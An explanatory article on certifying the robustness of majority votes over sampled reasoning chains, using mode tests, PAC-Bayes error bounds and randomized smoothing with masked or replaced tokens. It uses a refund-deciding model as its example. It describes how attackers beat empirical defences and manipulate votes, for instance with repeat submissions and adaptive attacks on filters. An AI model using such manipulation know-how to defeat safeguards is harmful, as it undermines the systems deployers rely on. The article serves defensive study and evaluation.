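# Can repeated sampled reasoning give provable robustness guarantees?

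## What a robustness certificate promises and what repeated sampling does

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. They pick each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different chains and sometimes different answers. Many systems make use of this variation by running the model several times and returning the answer that most runs reach. Adversarial robustness concerns whether someone who controls part of a model's input can change its output. The question here is whether a vote over many runs can provably withstand such an attacker.

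Suppose a shop uses a reasoning model to decide on refunds. The prompt contains the shop's rules and the customer's email, the model answers 11 times, and the shop acts on the majority. On an honest email, eight reasoning chains end in "no" and three in "yes". Suppose the customer can edit part of the email before sending it. The shop can write a few hundred manipulative emails and count how many fail to change the majority to "yes". Or it can look for a proof that no email of a certain kind changes it.

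A robustness claim first needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, defines as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a proof, the most important part is the attacker's capabilities, meaning the exact set of changes the attacker may make, such as replacing up to d tokens of the email. The attacker's knowledge mostly doesn't matter, because a proof about every change in the set also covers the change that an attacker with full access to the model would find, as long as the attacker cannot predict the defender's random draws. A proof about d replaced tokens does not cover a customer who writes a whole new email. Attack success rates also depend on the threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of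 AI for physical systems, warns against comparing rates across threat models.

Empirical robustness is the share of tested attacks that failed. It is easy to measure but has a poor record of predicting how a defence will hold up against new attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs that one pair of researchers bypassed, and 13 published defences that another team broke with attacks tailored to each. One reason is that a weak attack can make a defence look strong. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked a Llama model behind a filter that rejects odd-looking text. Their attack succeeded on 88% of harmful prompts, but on only 9% when they stopped ensuring that the tokens they optimised were the tokens the model would actually read. An evaluator who overlooked that detail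 would have reported that the defence stops about nine attacks in ten.

A certificate is a proof that no attack inside the threat model changes a given property of the output. Often the proof holds only with a stated high probability, such as 99%, because it relies on samples. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the certificate holds at one input, so a short email and a long one may have different radii under the same defence. Most certificates are conservative, so an attack may or may not exist where the proof fails. A system's true robustness therefore lies between the certified level and the level at which known attacks succeed, and for language models this gap can be wide.

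### Voting over sampled chains

How much two chains differ depends on the temperature. The model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and turns the results into probabilities. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the top-scoring token, while at higher temperatures it picks other tokens more often. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced voting over chains sampled this way. They ran Google's PaLM model 40 times per question at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single chain of top-scoring tokens to 74.4%. They suggested that correct chains tend to agree on the answer more than mistaken chains do, even when their reasoning differs.

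With only two possible answers and an odd number of votes n, the arithmetic is the same as for tossing a biased coin. If each chain reaches the desired answer with probability p, the majority reaches it with probability

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n.

| Chance per chain | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes |
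|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.92 | above 0.9999 |

With 11 votes, a 0.7 chance that each chain is correct becomes a 0.92 chance that the majority is correct, which is why people vote. But a 0.4 chance becomes 0.25. Voting pushes the outcome away from one half in whichever direction it already leans, and more votes push it further. This can hurt or help an attacker. An edit that lowers the chance per chain from 0.7 to 0.6 does the shop little harm, and almost none at 101 votes. An edit that lowers it from 0.7 to 0.4 takes the 11-vote majority from 0.92 to 0.25, a much larger drop than for a single chain.

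The formula assumes independent chains, which is fair for a fixed prompt because each run draws fresh random numbers. But all the chains share the prompt, which the attacker edits.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread across different wrong answers. The result then depends on the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, prove that as chains are added, the vote's error shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, and the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially if it is negative. Negative margins are common on hard questions. With nine chains per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4%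 of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, at least one chain had found the right answer in about a quarter of those cases.

Average accuracy can rise even when voting hurts on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet the vote was less likely to be right than a single chain on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. A few large gains outweighed many losses. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and were not trained for long reasoning. A stronger model would have fewer questions on which voting hurts, but voting would still lower its accuracy on those, and an attacker would only need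 to alter a question enough to make it one of them.

### How much a sample of votes proves

So far we have treated p as known, but the shop sees only eight votes out of eleven. To get a certificate from samples, a defender needs a lower bound on p that holds with a stated confidence. The standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k successes in n independent trials, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes is exactly α. With α = 0.01, the procedure gives a bound that is too high at most one time in a hundred.

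When all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). At 99% confidence, a thousand successes in a thousand samples support only p ≥ 0.01^(1/1000), or 0.9954, and reaching 0.999 takes about 4,600 samples without a failure. Small votes give much weaker bounds. Eleven chains out of eleven support p ≥ 0.66. Eight out of eleven support only p ≥ 0.34, so the shop cannot show at this confidence that "no" is its model's most likely answer.

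If a defender uses the same votes to pick the leading answer and to bound its probability, the bound can be too high because that answer may have led by chance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this by using a first batch of 100 samples to guess the leading answer and a fresh batch of 100,000 to bound its probability. They worked with image classifiers, which answer in milliseconds, whereas a reasoning model may need minutes for a single chain.

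### Two sources of chance

All the randomness in the refund example is decoding randomness, which comes from the model sampling its tokens. A defender can add a second source, prompt noise, by randomly changing the prompt before the model reads it, for instance by masking each token of the email with some probability β. The two sources look alike in a tally of votes, and the clean probability p_A, the chance of the desired output when there is no attack, is taken over both.

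Sampled reasoning and prompt noise differ in what the defender can calculate when the prompt changes. Editing the email changes the distribution over reasoning chains by an amount that depends on the model's billions of weights, and votes sampled on the original email don't bound that change. With prompt noise, the defender chooses the noise distribution and can calculate how much the noisy versions of the two emails overlap. If the shop masks nine tokens in ten at random and the customer has replaced one, the replaced token is hidden nine times out of ten, and the model then receives the same text as it would have from the original email. Randomized smoothing uses this overlap to bound how much the edit can change the output probabilities, whatever the model does with the text.

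The method comes from image classification. Researchers had known since the early 2010s that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and better attacks soon defeated most of the defences they proposed. Lecuyer and colleagues then proposed classifying many copies of the image, each with random noise added to its pixels, and returning the most common label. Using mathematics from data privacy, they proved that small changes to the image could not alter the result. Li and colleagues improved the bound, and Cohen and colleagues found the best one obtainable from the label probabilities alone. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was both correct and certified on 49% of test images against changes of total size 0.5, roughly enough to shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range. At size 3.0 the figure was 12%. Certifying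 one image took 110 seconds. The theorem places no conditions on the classifier, which may itself be random, so a reasoning model could in principle take its place. But while an image remains usable when a little noise is added to its pixels, text is discrete, as NIST points out, and an attack on it has to respect meaning. Text therefore needs a different kind of noise and a different measure of distance.

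### Three promises that go by the name of guarantee

Papers on repeated sampling offer guarantees of quite different things, and the word alone does not tell a reader which.

Some guarantees concern the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give to one exact prompt. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that checks the answers as they are sampled and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The probability that it ever certifies an answer other than the unique mode stays below a level chosen in advance. The paper states that certifying the mode is different from showing that the answer is correct. It is also different from showing that the answer is robust, because the proof requires every sample to come from the same distribution, and therefore from the same prompt. If the customer has doctored the email, the test finds the model's most likely answer to the doctored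 email, and the error guarantee still holds.

A bound on average error covers a population of questions. Li and Long let gpt-4.1-mini vote over 1, 3, 5 or 9 chains on 659 GSM8K problems with known answers, chose the setting that did best, and certified with 95% confidence that its error rate on problems of this kind is at most 0.109. Its error rate on the problems they had held back was 0.039. Part of this gap arises because their bound allows them to choose a setting after seeing the results and to stop collecting data at any time. When they instead applied an ordinary 95% bound to the best of 25 settings, it failed in 22.5% of trials. Because the problems have known answers, the certificate bounds how often the model is wrong, which a test for the mode cannot do. But it applies only to problems drawn at random from the same population. An attacker who can choose the question may always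 pick from the roughly 4% that the model gets wrong, and one who can edit the question may produce questions unlike any in the sample.

Adversarial robustness requires that no allowed change to a given prompt alters the answer. Chen and colleagues express this requirement as a minimum. Let g(x) be the average score of the model's output over the prompt noise, for instance the probability that a safety filter flags prompt x as harmful. The system is certified at x for distance d if the lowest value of g(x′) among all prompts x′ within distance d of x is at least a threshold τ. This definition covers every change the attacker is allowed to make, which a test for the mode or a bound on average error does not, so the shop needs a guarantee of this form to answer its question about the edited email.

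With two possible answers, the usual threshold is one half, and a certificate that the desired answer's probability stays above one half under attack guarantees the result only for a vote of unlimited size. If the attacker can push that probability down to 0.51, a majority vote of 11 chains returns the desired answer only 53% of the time. Cohen and colleagues noticed a version of this problem, in which an attacker just inside the certified radius makes the system abstain repeatedly, and suggested certifying a margin above the threshold instead.

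The other limit is that a smoothing certificate guarantees a constant output but doesn't show whether that output is right. Rosenfeld (2020) stresses this in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". If the shop's model misreads the refund rules and says "no" to a customer who deserves the money, the certificate can be just as strong for that "no" as for a correct answer.

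## The view that agreement between sampled answers can be certified

To certify the vote itself, a defender samples reasoning chains independently and analyzes their answers statistically. The defender can then show, at a chosen confidence level, that the vote has found the mode, the model's most likely answer to the prompt. This does not require knowing the right answer, inspecting the model's weights or adding noise to the prompt.

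Certification stops an attacker who never changes the prompt. Suppose the refund model answers "yes" to a certain email 30% of the time, and the customer sends that email 20 times. If the shop acts on a single chain each time, the customer has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one "yes". With a majority vote of 11 chains, the chance is still about 80%, because each vote is wrong 8% of the time. If the shop instead pays only when a test certifies "yes" as the mode, and the test has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying it wrongly, the chance that any of the 20 attempts succeeds is at most 2%.

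### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The shop needs to know how many chains to draw. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove that with k possible answers and a gap δ between the probabilities of the top two, a vote over n independent chains misses the mode with probability at most

(k − 1) · e^(−nδ²/2).

With two answers and a gap of 0.2, 150 chains bring this just below 5%. But the defender doesn't know the gap, and it is unsound to watch the votes and stop once the lead looks large. An ordinary confidence level holds for one look at the data, and someone who looks after every chain gets many chances to stop on a lead that arose by chance.

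Their solution, the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC), imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new chain that the leading answer will beat the runner-up. If the leader is actually no more likely than its rival, no bet is favourable and the gambler's expected wealth never rises. (A martingale is the wealth process of a fair game.) Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the chance of such wealth ever reaching 1/ε is at most ε, however long the game lasts. The defender can therefore check the wealth after every chain, and if it reaches 20, that is evidence at the 5% level that the leader is more likely than the runner-up.

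MMC runs two of these games at once, one between the leader and the runner-up and the other between the leader and all the remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both games reach 1/ε. With the second game, the defender doesn't need a separate game against every possible answer, because an answer that is more likely than all the others together is also more likely than each of them.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two answers, the expected number of chains is roughly

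N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε).

| Top two probabilities | Gap | Approximate chains at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 37 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 150 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 600 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 15,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed. Better statistics won't remove this growth for methods that see only the final answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rate that any such method can reach at high confidence, and for small gaps that rate depends on the gap in the same way.

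Stopping early therefore saves only a modest number of chains on hard questions. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan ran MMC on MATH-500 with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an error level of 10% and a limit of 100 chains per problem. It used 74.9 chains on average, and accuracy was 62.2%, the same as with all 100. With a limit of 10 chains, it used 9.7 on average.

They also found that certificates need fewer sampled chains when the model is trained on its own votes and rewarded for a clear lead. With this training, the average fell to 67.2 chains and accuracy rose to 85.6%. They prove that this kind of training widens the lead of whichever answer is ahead, so it would make a wrong answer easier to certify on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

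### CITE step by step

MMC's combined game works poorly when a model gives many different answers. Suppose the leader has probability 0.30, the runner-up 0.10, and 60 other answers 0.01 each. The leader is three times as likely as any rival, but the 60 other answers add up to 0.60, so MMC will almost never certify the leader. Ota and colleagues designed CITE for such cases. It also guards against a strong rival that hasn't appeared in the sample. But it requires the defender to name the target answer before the test begins, for instance by taking the leader of a separate pilot batch.

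CITE can go wrong in three ways and gives each a third of the permitted error. At ε = 0.05, each share is 1/60, so the gambler's wealth has to reach 60 instead of 20.

**The pairwise bet.** The gambler stakes a fraction λ of current wealth on each chain. A vote for the target multiplies wealth by 1 + λ, a vote for the rival multiplies it by 1 − λ, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. After a number of chains the wealth is

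(1 + λ)^(votes for the target) · (1 − λ)^(votes for the rival).

With λ = 0.5, 12 votes to 1 give 1.5¹² × 0.5 ≈ 65, which passes the threshold of 60. Ten votes to none give 58, which falls just short, and the shop's eight votes to three give only 3.2. With a larger λ, the money grows faster during a run of votes for the leading answer but shrinks more with each vote for the rival, so CITE divides its starting money among several values of λ and adds up the results. CITE runs this test against the current runner-up.

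For each candidate value q, a second gambler bets that the target's true probability is higher than q. CITE's lower bound on that probability, L, is the largest q at which this gambler's wealth has reached 60. If 12 of 13 votes go to the target and the gambler uses only the stake λ = 1, then L ≈ 0.51.

**The bound on unseen answers.** An answer with probability u appears in none of t independent chains with probability (1 − u)^t. CITE computes an upper bound U on the probability of any unseen answer, the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u is at most ε/3. Dividing by u accounts for the number of possible unseen answers, since there can be thousands of rare ones but only a few common ones. It gives each answer an error allowance proportional to its probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, the allowances add up to ε/3 even if the list of possible answers is infinite. After 13 chains,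 U ≈ 0.33.

**The stopping rule.** CITE certifies the target as soon as the pairwise wealth is at least 60 and L is greater than U. In the example of 12 votes to 1, the pairwise test passes and L is 0.51 while U is 0.33, so CITE stops. If the money were spread over several stakes, CITE would need somewhat more votes. At the 0.1% level that the shop used against the repeat customer, the pairwise threshold is 3,000, which takes 20 unanimous votes at λ = 0.5.

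The probability of a false certificate is at most ε. If the target is not the unique mode, some rival is at least as likely. If this rival has appeared in the sample, it has no more votes than the runner-up, so the gambler's wealth against it is at least as high as against the runner-up and must also have reached 60, which happens with probability at most ε/3. If the rival has not appeared, L can exceed U only if L is too high or U is too low, each of which has probability at most ε/3.

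Writing p for the target's probability and δ for its lead over the next answer, Ota and colleagues show that the expected number of chains is at most a constant times

[ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / δ² + [ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p)] / p.

The term with δ² reflects the chains needed to beat the runner-up, and the term with p reflects those needed to rule out unseen answers. Neither depends on how many different answers the model might give. In their simulations, meeting the unseen-answer condition took between about 14/p and 20/p chains, which would be roughly 50 to 70 for a leader with probability 0.30. They also prove a lower limit on the number of chains needed by any test with the same guarantee, and CITE comes within logarithmic factors of it unless p is very small.

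On real models, the number of chains needed for certification varied greatly with the task. With Qwen3-30B on ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room decisions, CITE certified at least 98% of targets after about 12 chains on average. A simpler test with a fixed sample size certified 11% even with 256 chains or more. On olympiad-level science questions, gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, and with up to 1,024 chains CITE certified about twice as many targets as MMC. The two methods differed by at most 5.4 percentage points on the emergency-room cases, where a few answers dominate. To measure false certificates, Ota and colleagues made the runner-up the target. The highest false-certificate rate across all methods and settings was 5.2%, for gpt-oss-20b on ER-REASON, and the rate was at most 1.2% for every other pairing of model and benchmark.

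Huang and colleagues reduce the number of chains needed by using the probability the model gives each option at the end of a chain, instead of only the sampled answer. One chain from a small Llama model ended with probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 for the four options, which is more informative than the answer "B" alone. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux, the method needed 46% to 96% fewer chains than methods that see only answers. It saves nothing when every chain puts all its probability on one option, and would save almost nothing for models that come close to that. In chains from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the majority, Bahuguna found that the model gave its chosen answer letter a median of at least 700 million times the probability of the next option.

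### Chains that share more than a prompt

These guarantees hold exactly for independent chains sampled from one prompt. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) work out what happens when the chains are dependent or come from different prompts.

To save computation, some systems sample the opening of a chain once and then branch many continuations from it. The votes then show which answer is most likely after that opening, but adding continuations doesn't show which answers other openings would lead to. If any two votes have correlation ρ, the average of n votes is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.09, a million votes are only as precise as about 11 independent ones. In the refund example, shared openings would make the result depend on luck again, which the certificate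 was meant to prevent, because the customer gets a new opening with each submission.

A certificate for a single prompt applies only to that prompt, not to the model's performance in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On average, the answer that led in a pilot batch had less than half of the total probability, yet a test with a nominal error level of 5% crossed its threshold on 24% of the problems. Each of those problems may well have a clear majority answer, so the individual certificates can be sound. The 5% guarantee fails only if one takes a single certificate as proof that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME problems. That claim needs evidence from many problems, and for a fixed number of chains, drawing one chain from each of as many problems as possible gives the most information.

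### How often agreement misleads

A certified mode may still be wrong, and the risk depends on how a model's errors are spread across answers. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored responses to a question, eight of them correct. If the 12 wrong responses all have the same answer, a vote over nine randomly chosen responses is right 20.5% of the time. If they have 12 different answers, the vote is right 97.8% of the time, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

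Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose users can switch reasoning on or off while the weights stay the same. This avoids comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which would also differ in training data and much else. The study took eight samples for each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, this probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model when reasoning was on, and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. It rose for both models on all five benchmarks. Since reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had made at least two errors. The probability rose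 in all nine model-benchmark comparisons that had enough problems left.

Reasoning also made errors rarer, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. In Althoubi's data the two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 voting recovered a quarter of the available accuracy gain with or without reasoning. That is reassuring for someone who votes to raise average accuracy, but less so for someone who uses disagreement to detect mistakes, because the samples agree on a larger share of the mistakes that remain, and a test for the mode will certify those sooner.

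The evidence on how well agreement predicts correctness is mixed. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that on MATH-500 the leading answer's margin shrank as problems got harder, even though the model wasn't told which were hard. The signal is weaker on harder material. Bahuguna found that voting reduced two small models' accuracy on most GPQA Diamond questions. On the questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama did better on the questions with the lowest agreement. Bahuguna then tried a rule that accepted the leading answer from eight pilot chains if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 chains. For both models, accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always voting over 64. The rule used about a third fewer chains but did not identify the questions on which voting lowers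 accuracy.

These two models are small and old, but the problem also appears in a larger one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 samples. By Althoubi's account, gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact figure is uncertain because the samples came from students' separate runs, with no record of the model version. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from the options' positions in the list. A certificate computed on the original order would still have been valid, because it concerns the model's most probable answer to that exact prompt.

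### Certificates that use known answers

Since votes alone can't reveal whether the favourite answer is right, a bound on errors has to use questions with known answers. The PAC-Bayes certificate of Li and Long does this for a complete procedure, including the prompt template, the temperature, the number of chains and the rule for stopping. PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of results that let someone choose a procedure after seeing the data and charge for that choice. Before the data arrive, the engineer assigns each candidate procedure a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Suppose the engineer ends up choosing a procedure with weight w, whose error rate on n labelled questions is r. With probability at least 1 − α, its true error rate R satisfies

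kl(r, R) ≤ [ln(1/w) + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/α)] / n,

where kl(r, R) = r · ln(r/R) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) measures how badly a true rate of R would fit an observed rate of r. The inequality holds for every procedure and every n at once, so the engineer can compare procedures freely and stop collecting labels at any time.

In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, the best of the four settings was five chains, with an error rate of 0.039 on the 659 labelled problems. The numerator is about 21.3. Choosing among four equally weighted options contributes 1.4 of this, and the 95% confidence level contributes 3.0. Most of the remaining 16.9 comes from allowing the engineer to stop at any time. Dividing the numerator by 659 gives 0.032, and the certified error rate of 0.109 is the largest true error rate that satisfies the inequality. If the engineer had fixed the number of problems in advance,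 a simpler version of the bound would have given 0.066, much closer to the error rate on held-out problems.

Choosing a procedure after looking at the data makes an ordinary 95% upper bound fail too often, so the bound needs to account for that choice. For a procedure chosen beforehand, the ordinary bound failed between 4.2% and 6.8% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%. When Li and Long first picked the best of four or five procedures, it failed more than 8% of the time, and with 25 procedures it failed 22.5% of the time, as described earlier. The PAC-Bayes bound held in all 12,000 trials, which also shows how conservative it is.

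Certification takes more labels as the system becomes more accurate. To certify an error rate within a factor of two of the truth, an engineer choosing among four procedures needs about 200 labelled questions if the true rate is 20%, about 1,400 if it is 5% and about 8,900 if it is 1%. Adding labels also doesn't make the vote itself more accurate. On MATH-500, the vote's measured error rates were 0.296 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.268 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the certified bounds were 0.470 and 0.491. More labels would bring the bounds closer to the measured rates, while more chains would only settle the vote more firmly on the wrong answers.

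The shop can use both kinds of certificate together by making CITE the stopping rule in Li and Long's procedure. It would act on an email only when CITE certifies the answer, pass the rest to a person, and use past emails with known outcomes to bound how often it acts wrongly. It would then have a proof, at the chosen confidence, that its answer to this exact email is not an accident of sampling, and another that it rarely acts wrongly on emails from the same source as those past emails. Neither proof covers an email that a customer has rewritten to fool the model, because the model's most likely answer may differ for the rewritten email, which does not come from that source.

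## The view that noise added to the prompt can certify a reasoning model

The shop can get a guarantee about edited emails by randomly masking some of each email's tokens before every chain, which is randomized smoothing applied to text. The guarantee applies to masking and voting together, so the shop has to mask emails in production as well as in testing.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the Gaussian noise used for images, which shifts every pixel by a small random amount, is ill-defined for text. Chen and colleagues derive a certificate that works for any noise rule, as long as the defender can calculate p(z | x), the probability that the rule turns the prompt x into the noised prompt z.

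Let f(z) be a score between 0 and 1 for the system's output on z, such as 1 if it answers "no" to the refund and 0 if it answers "yes". The smoothed score is the average over the noise:

g(x) = Σ f(z) · p(z | x), summed over all z.

For the original email x, this average is the clean probability p_A, which the shop can estimate by sampling. The attacker instead sends x_adv, which differs from x in d tokens. The shop needs a lower bound on g(x_adv) that holds for every such email. It can't test them one by one, because a 200-token email has about 50 trillion versions with two tokens replaced.

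### The worst model that fits the votes

Chen and colleagues get around this by considering every function f′ with values between 0 and 1 whose average over noised copies of x is p_A. They then find the lowest average that any of these functions can have over noised copies of x_adv. The real model is one of these functions, so its average over noised copies of x_adv can't be lower than that minimum.

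Finding the minimum is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with goods that can be divided. Each noised email z is an item with weight p(z | x) and cost p(z | x_adv), and f′(z) is the fraction of it that goes into the bag. The bag must hold a total weight of exactly p_A, at the lowest possible cost. The solution is to take items in order of their cost per unit of weight, which is the likelihood ratio

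p(z | x_adv) / p(z | x),

starting with the lowest and taking only part of the last item if the whole doesn't fit. To see why this works, suppose someone had left out some of a low-ratio item but packed some of a high-ratio one. Swapping equal weights of the two would keep the bag full and lower the cost.

In the refund example, the worst model says "no" on noised emails that are more likely to come from the original and "yes" on those more likely to come from the edited version. It therefore looks reliable on the original and does as badly as possible after the edit. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson ranked outcomes by the same comparison of likelihoods to find the best test for telling two distributions apart, and Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument in their certificate for images.

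If the noise rule treats all positions and words alike, the minimum depends only on d, so replacing "the" with "a" uses up as much of the guarantee as replacing "denied" with "approved".

### Masking tokens

Suppose the shop masks each token of the email independently with probability β. The masks cover all d edited positions with probability β^d. In that case, the original and edited emails are equally likely to produce the resulting noised version, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Otherwise, the noised version of the original shows at least one word that the attacker replaced. The edited email could not have produced that version, so the ratio is 0.

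The items with ratio 0 have a total weight of 1 − β^d and cost nothing, so the worst model says "no" on as many of them as p_A allows. Only the rest of p_A has to come from noised emails that both versions can produce, where each unit of weight costs one unit. Hence

g(x_adv) ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

The bound also follows more directly from running the original and the edited email side by side, with the same masks and the same random numbers for the model's sampling. The two runs can differ only if the masks leave an edited position visible. This happens with probability 1 − β^d, so the share of "no" answers can't fall by more than that.

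If the shop wants the probability of "no" to stay at or above a threshold τ, it needs β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ. The certified radius is the largest whole number d that satisfies

d ≤ ln(1 − p_A + τ) / ln β.

This covers only replaced tokens. A customer who inserts or deletes a word shifts every token after it. Chen and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### Replacing tokens at random

Instead of masking a token, the defender can replace it, again with probability β, by a different token drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each particular replacement has probability α = β / (V − 1).

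In a language with four words, with β = 0.6 and one edited token, the noise keeps the token with probability 0.4 and changes it to each of the other three words with probability 0.2.

| Word after the noise | Probability from the original | Probability from the edited email | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One of the two unrelated words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
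| Attacker's word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

If p_A = 0.9, then in the worst model that 0.9 consists of 0.4 from the first row, 0.4 from the second and 0.1 from the third. These contribute 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 to the probability of "no", which therefore stays at or above 0.8. Masking at the same rate guarantees only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

For more than one edit, Chen and colleagues group the noised texts by two numbers. Among the d edited positions, i is the number at which the noised text differs from the original, and j is the number at which it differs from the attacked version. All texts in a group have the likelihood ratio (α / (1 − β))^(j − i), and the group's total weight is

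C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (V − 2)^(i + j − d) · α^i · (1 − β)^(d − i).

A computer therefore has to sort at most (d + 1)² groups, not every possible text.

The advantage over masking nearly disappears with a realistic vocabulary. Chen and colleagues used one with 50,257 tokens, so at β = 0.6 the noise turns an original word into the attacker's word about once in 84,000 times. In the example above, the first row keeps its weight of 0.4 but now contributes only 0.00001 to the guarantee, which falls from 0.8 to 0.50001. This happens because a visible original word now identifies which email the text came from almost as clearly as it does under masking.

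They also prove that random replacement never gives a weaker certificate than masking at the same p_A, if β is at most 1 − 1/V. Anyone with a masked email can turn it into a randomly replaced one, without seeing the original, by filling the masks with random tokens and occasionally changing a visible token. Any model that reads replaced text is therefore equivalent to a model that reads masked text and makes this conversion first. The minimum for masking already covers these models, so the minimum for replacement can't be lower. The two rules gave the same radius in 11 of the 12 settings compared at the full vocabulary size.

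An exception arises when p_A is almost exactly 1. Random replacement can turn any email into any other of the same length, so a model that always says "no" on noised copies of one email must say "no" on every email of that length. Masking guarantees only β^d in that case. But the shop can't show by sampling that p_A is exactly 1. In the one-token example with the full vocabulary, raising the guarantee from 0.6 to 0.96 at 99% confidence would take about 3.9 million chains without a "yes".

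Random replacement also makes the text harder to read because, unlike masking, it doesn't mark which words have changed. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to restore such text, it tended to change too many words and often turned harmful requests into harmless ones.

### Letting the model reason at random

The derivation doesn't require the model to give the same answer every time. For a reasoning model, let f(z) be the probability that a chain started from the noised prompt z ends in "no". The only condition on f is that it lies between 0 and 1, which is true of any probability. The average g(x) is then the probability of "no" over both the masks and the model's sampling, and the bound applies unchanged.

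If a model decodes without randomness, f can only be 0 or 1. This can give a tighter bound, which is found by solving a knapsack problem in which items can't be split. But a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to solve that problem in general, and Chen and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments. In practice, then, letting the model sample its reasoning doesn't weaken the certificate.

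The defender may process the text in any way after adding the noise, because all later steps become part of f. Chen and colleagues, for example, have a model reconstruct the missing words before a safety detector reads the prompt. The reasoning model could also reconstruct them, or reason at length, before it answers. But the guarantee requires each answer to depend on the email only through its noised copy. An agent that could open the original message in the shop's inbox would break the guarantee, because it could read the attacker's words that the masks had hidden.

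*CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for language models, filters the input before adding noise, then computes the certified radius over the filtered text. Editing one word of the input could change what such a filter keeps, so a guarantee about the original wording has to account for the filter too.

One experiment seems to contradict the claim that the guarantee holds for any model. *CertMoE* (2026) tested two existing certification methods, including one based on masking, on mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of their many subnetworks. On SST-2, a set of sentiment-labelled sentences, the failure rate of certificates in practice frequently exceeded 30%. The paper attributes the failures to the routing. But routing that depends only on the noised prompt is part of f, and the proof covers every f. If certificates fail far more often than their confidence level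 allows, either an assumption of the proof didn't hold or the test measured something other than the certified output. One possibility is that a model's answer depended on other requests in the same batch, which can happen when requests compete for the same subnetworks. A defender should therefore check that the deployed system meets the conditions of the proof.

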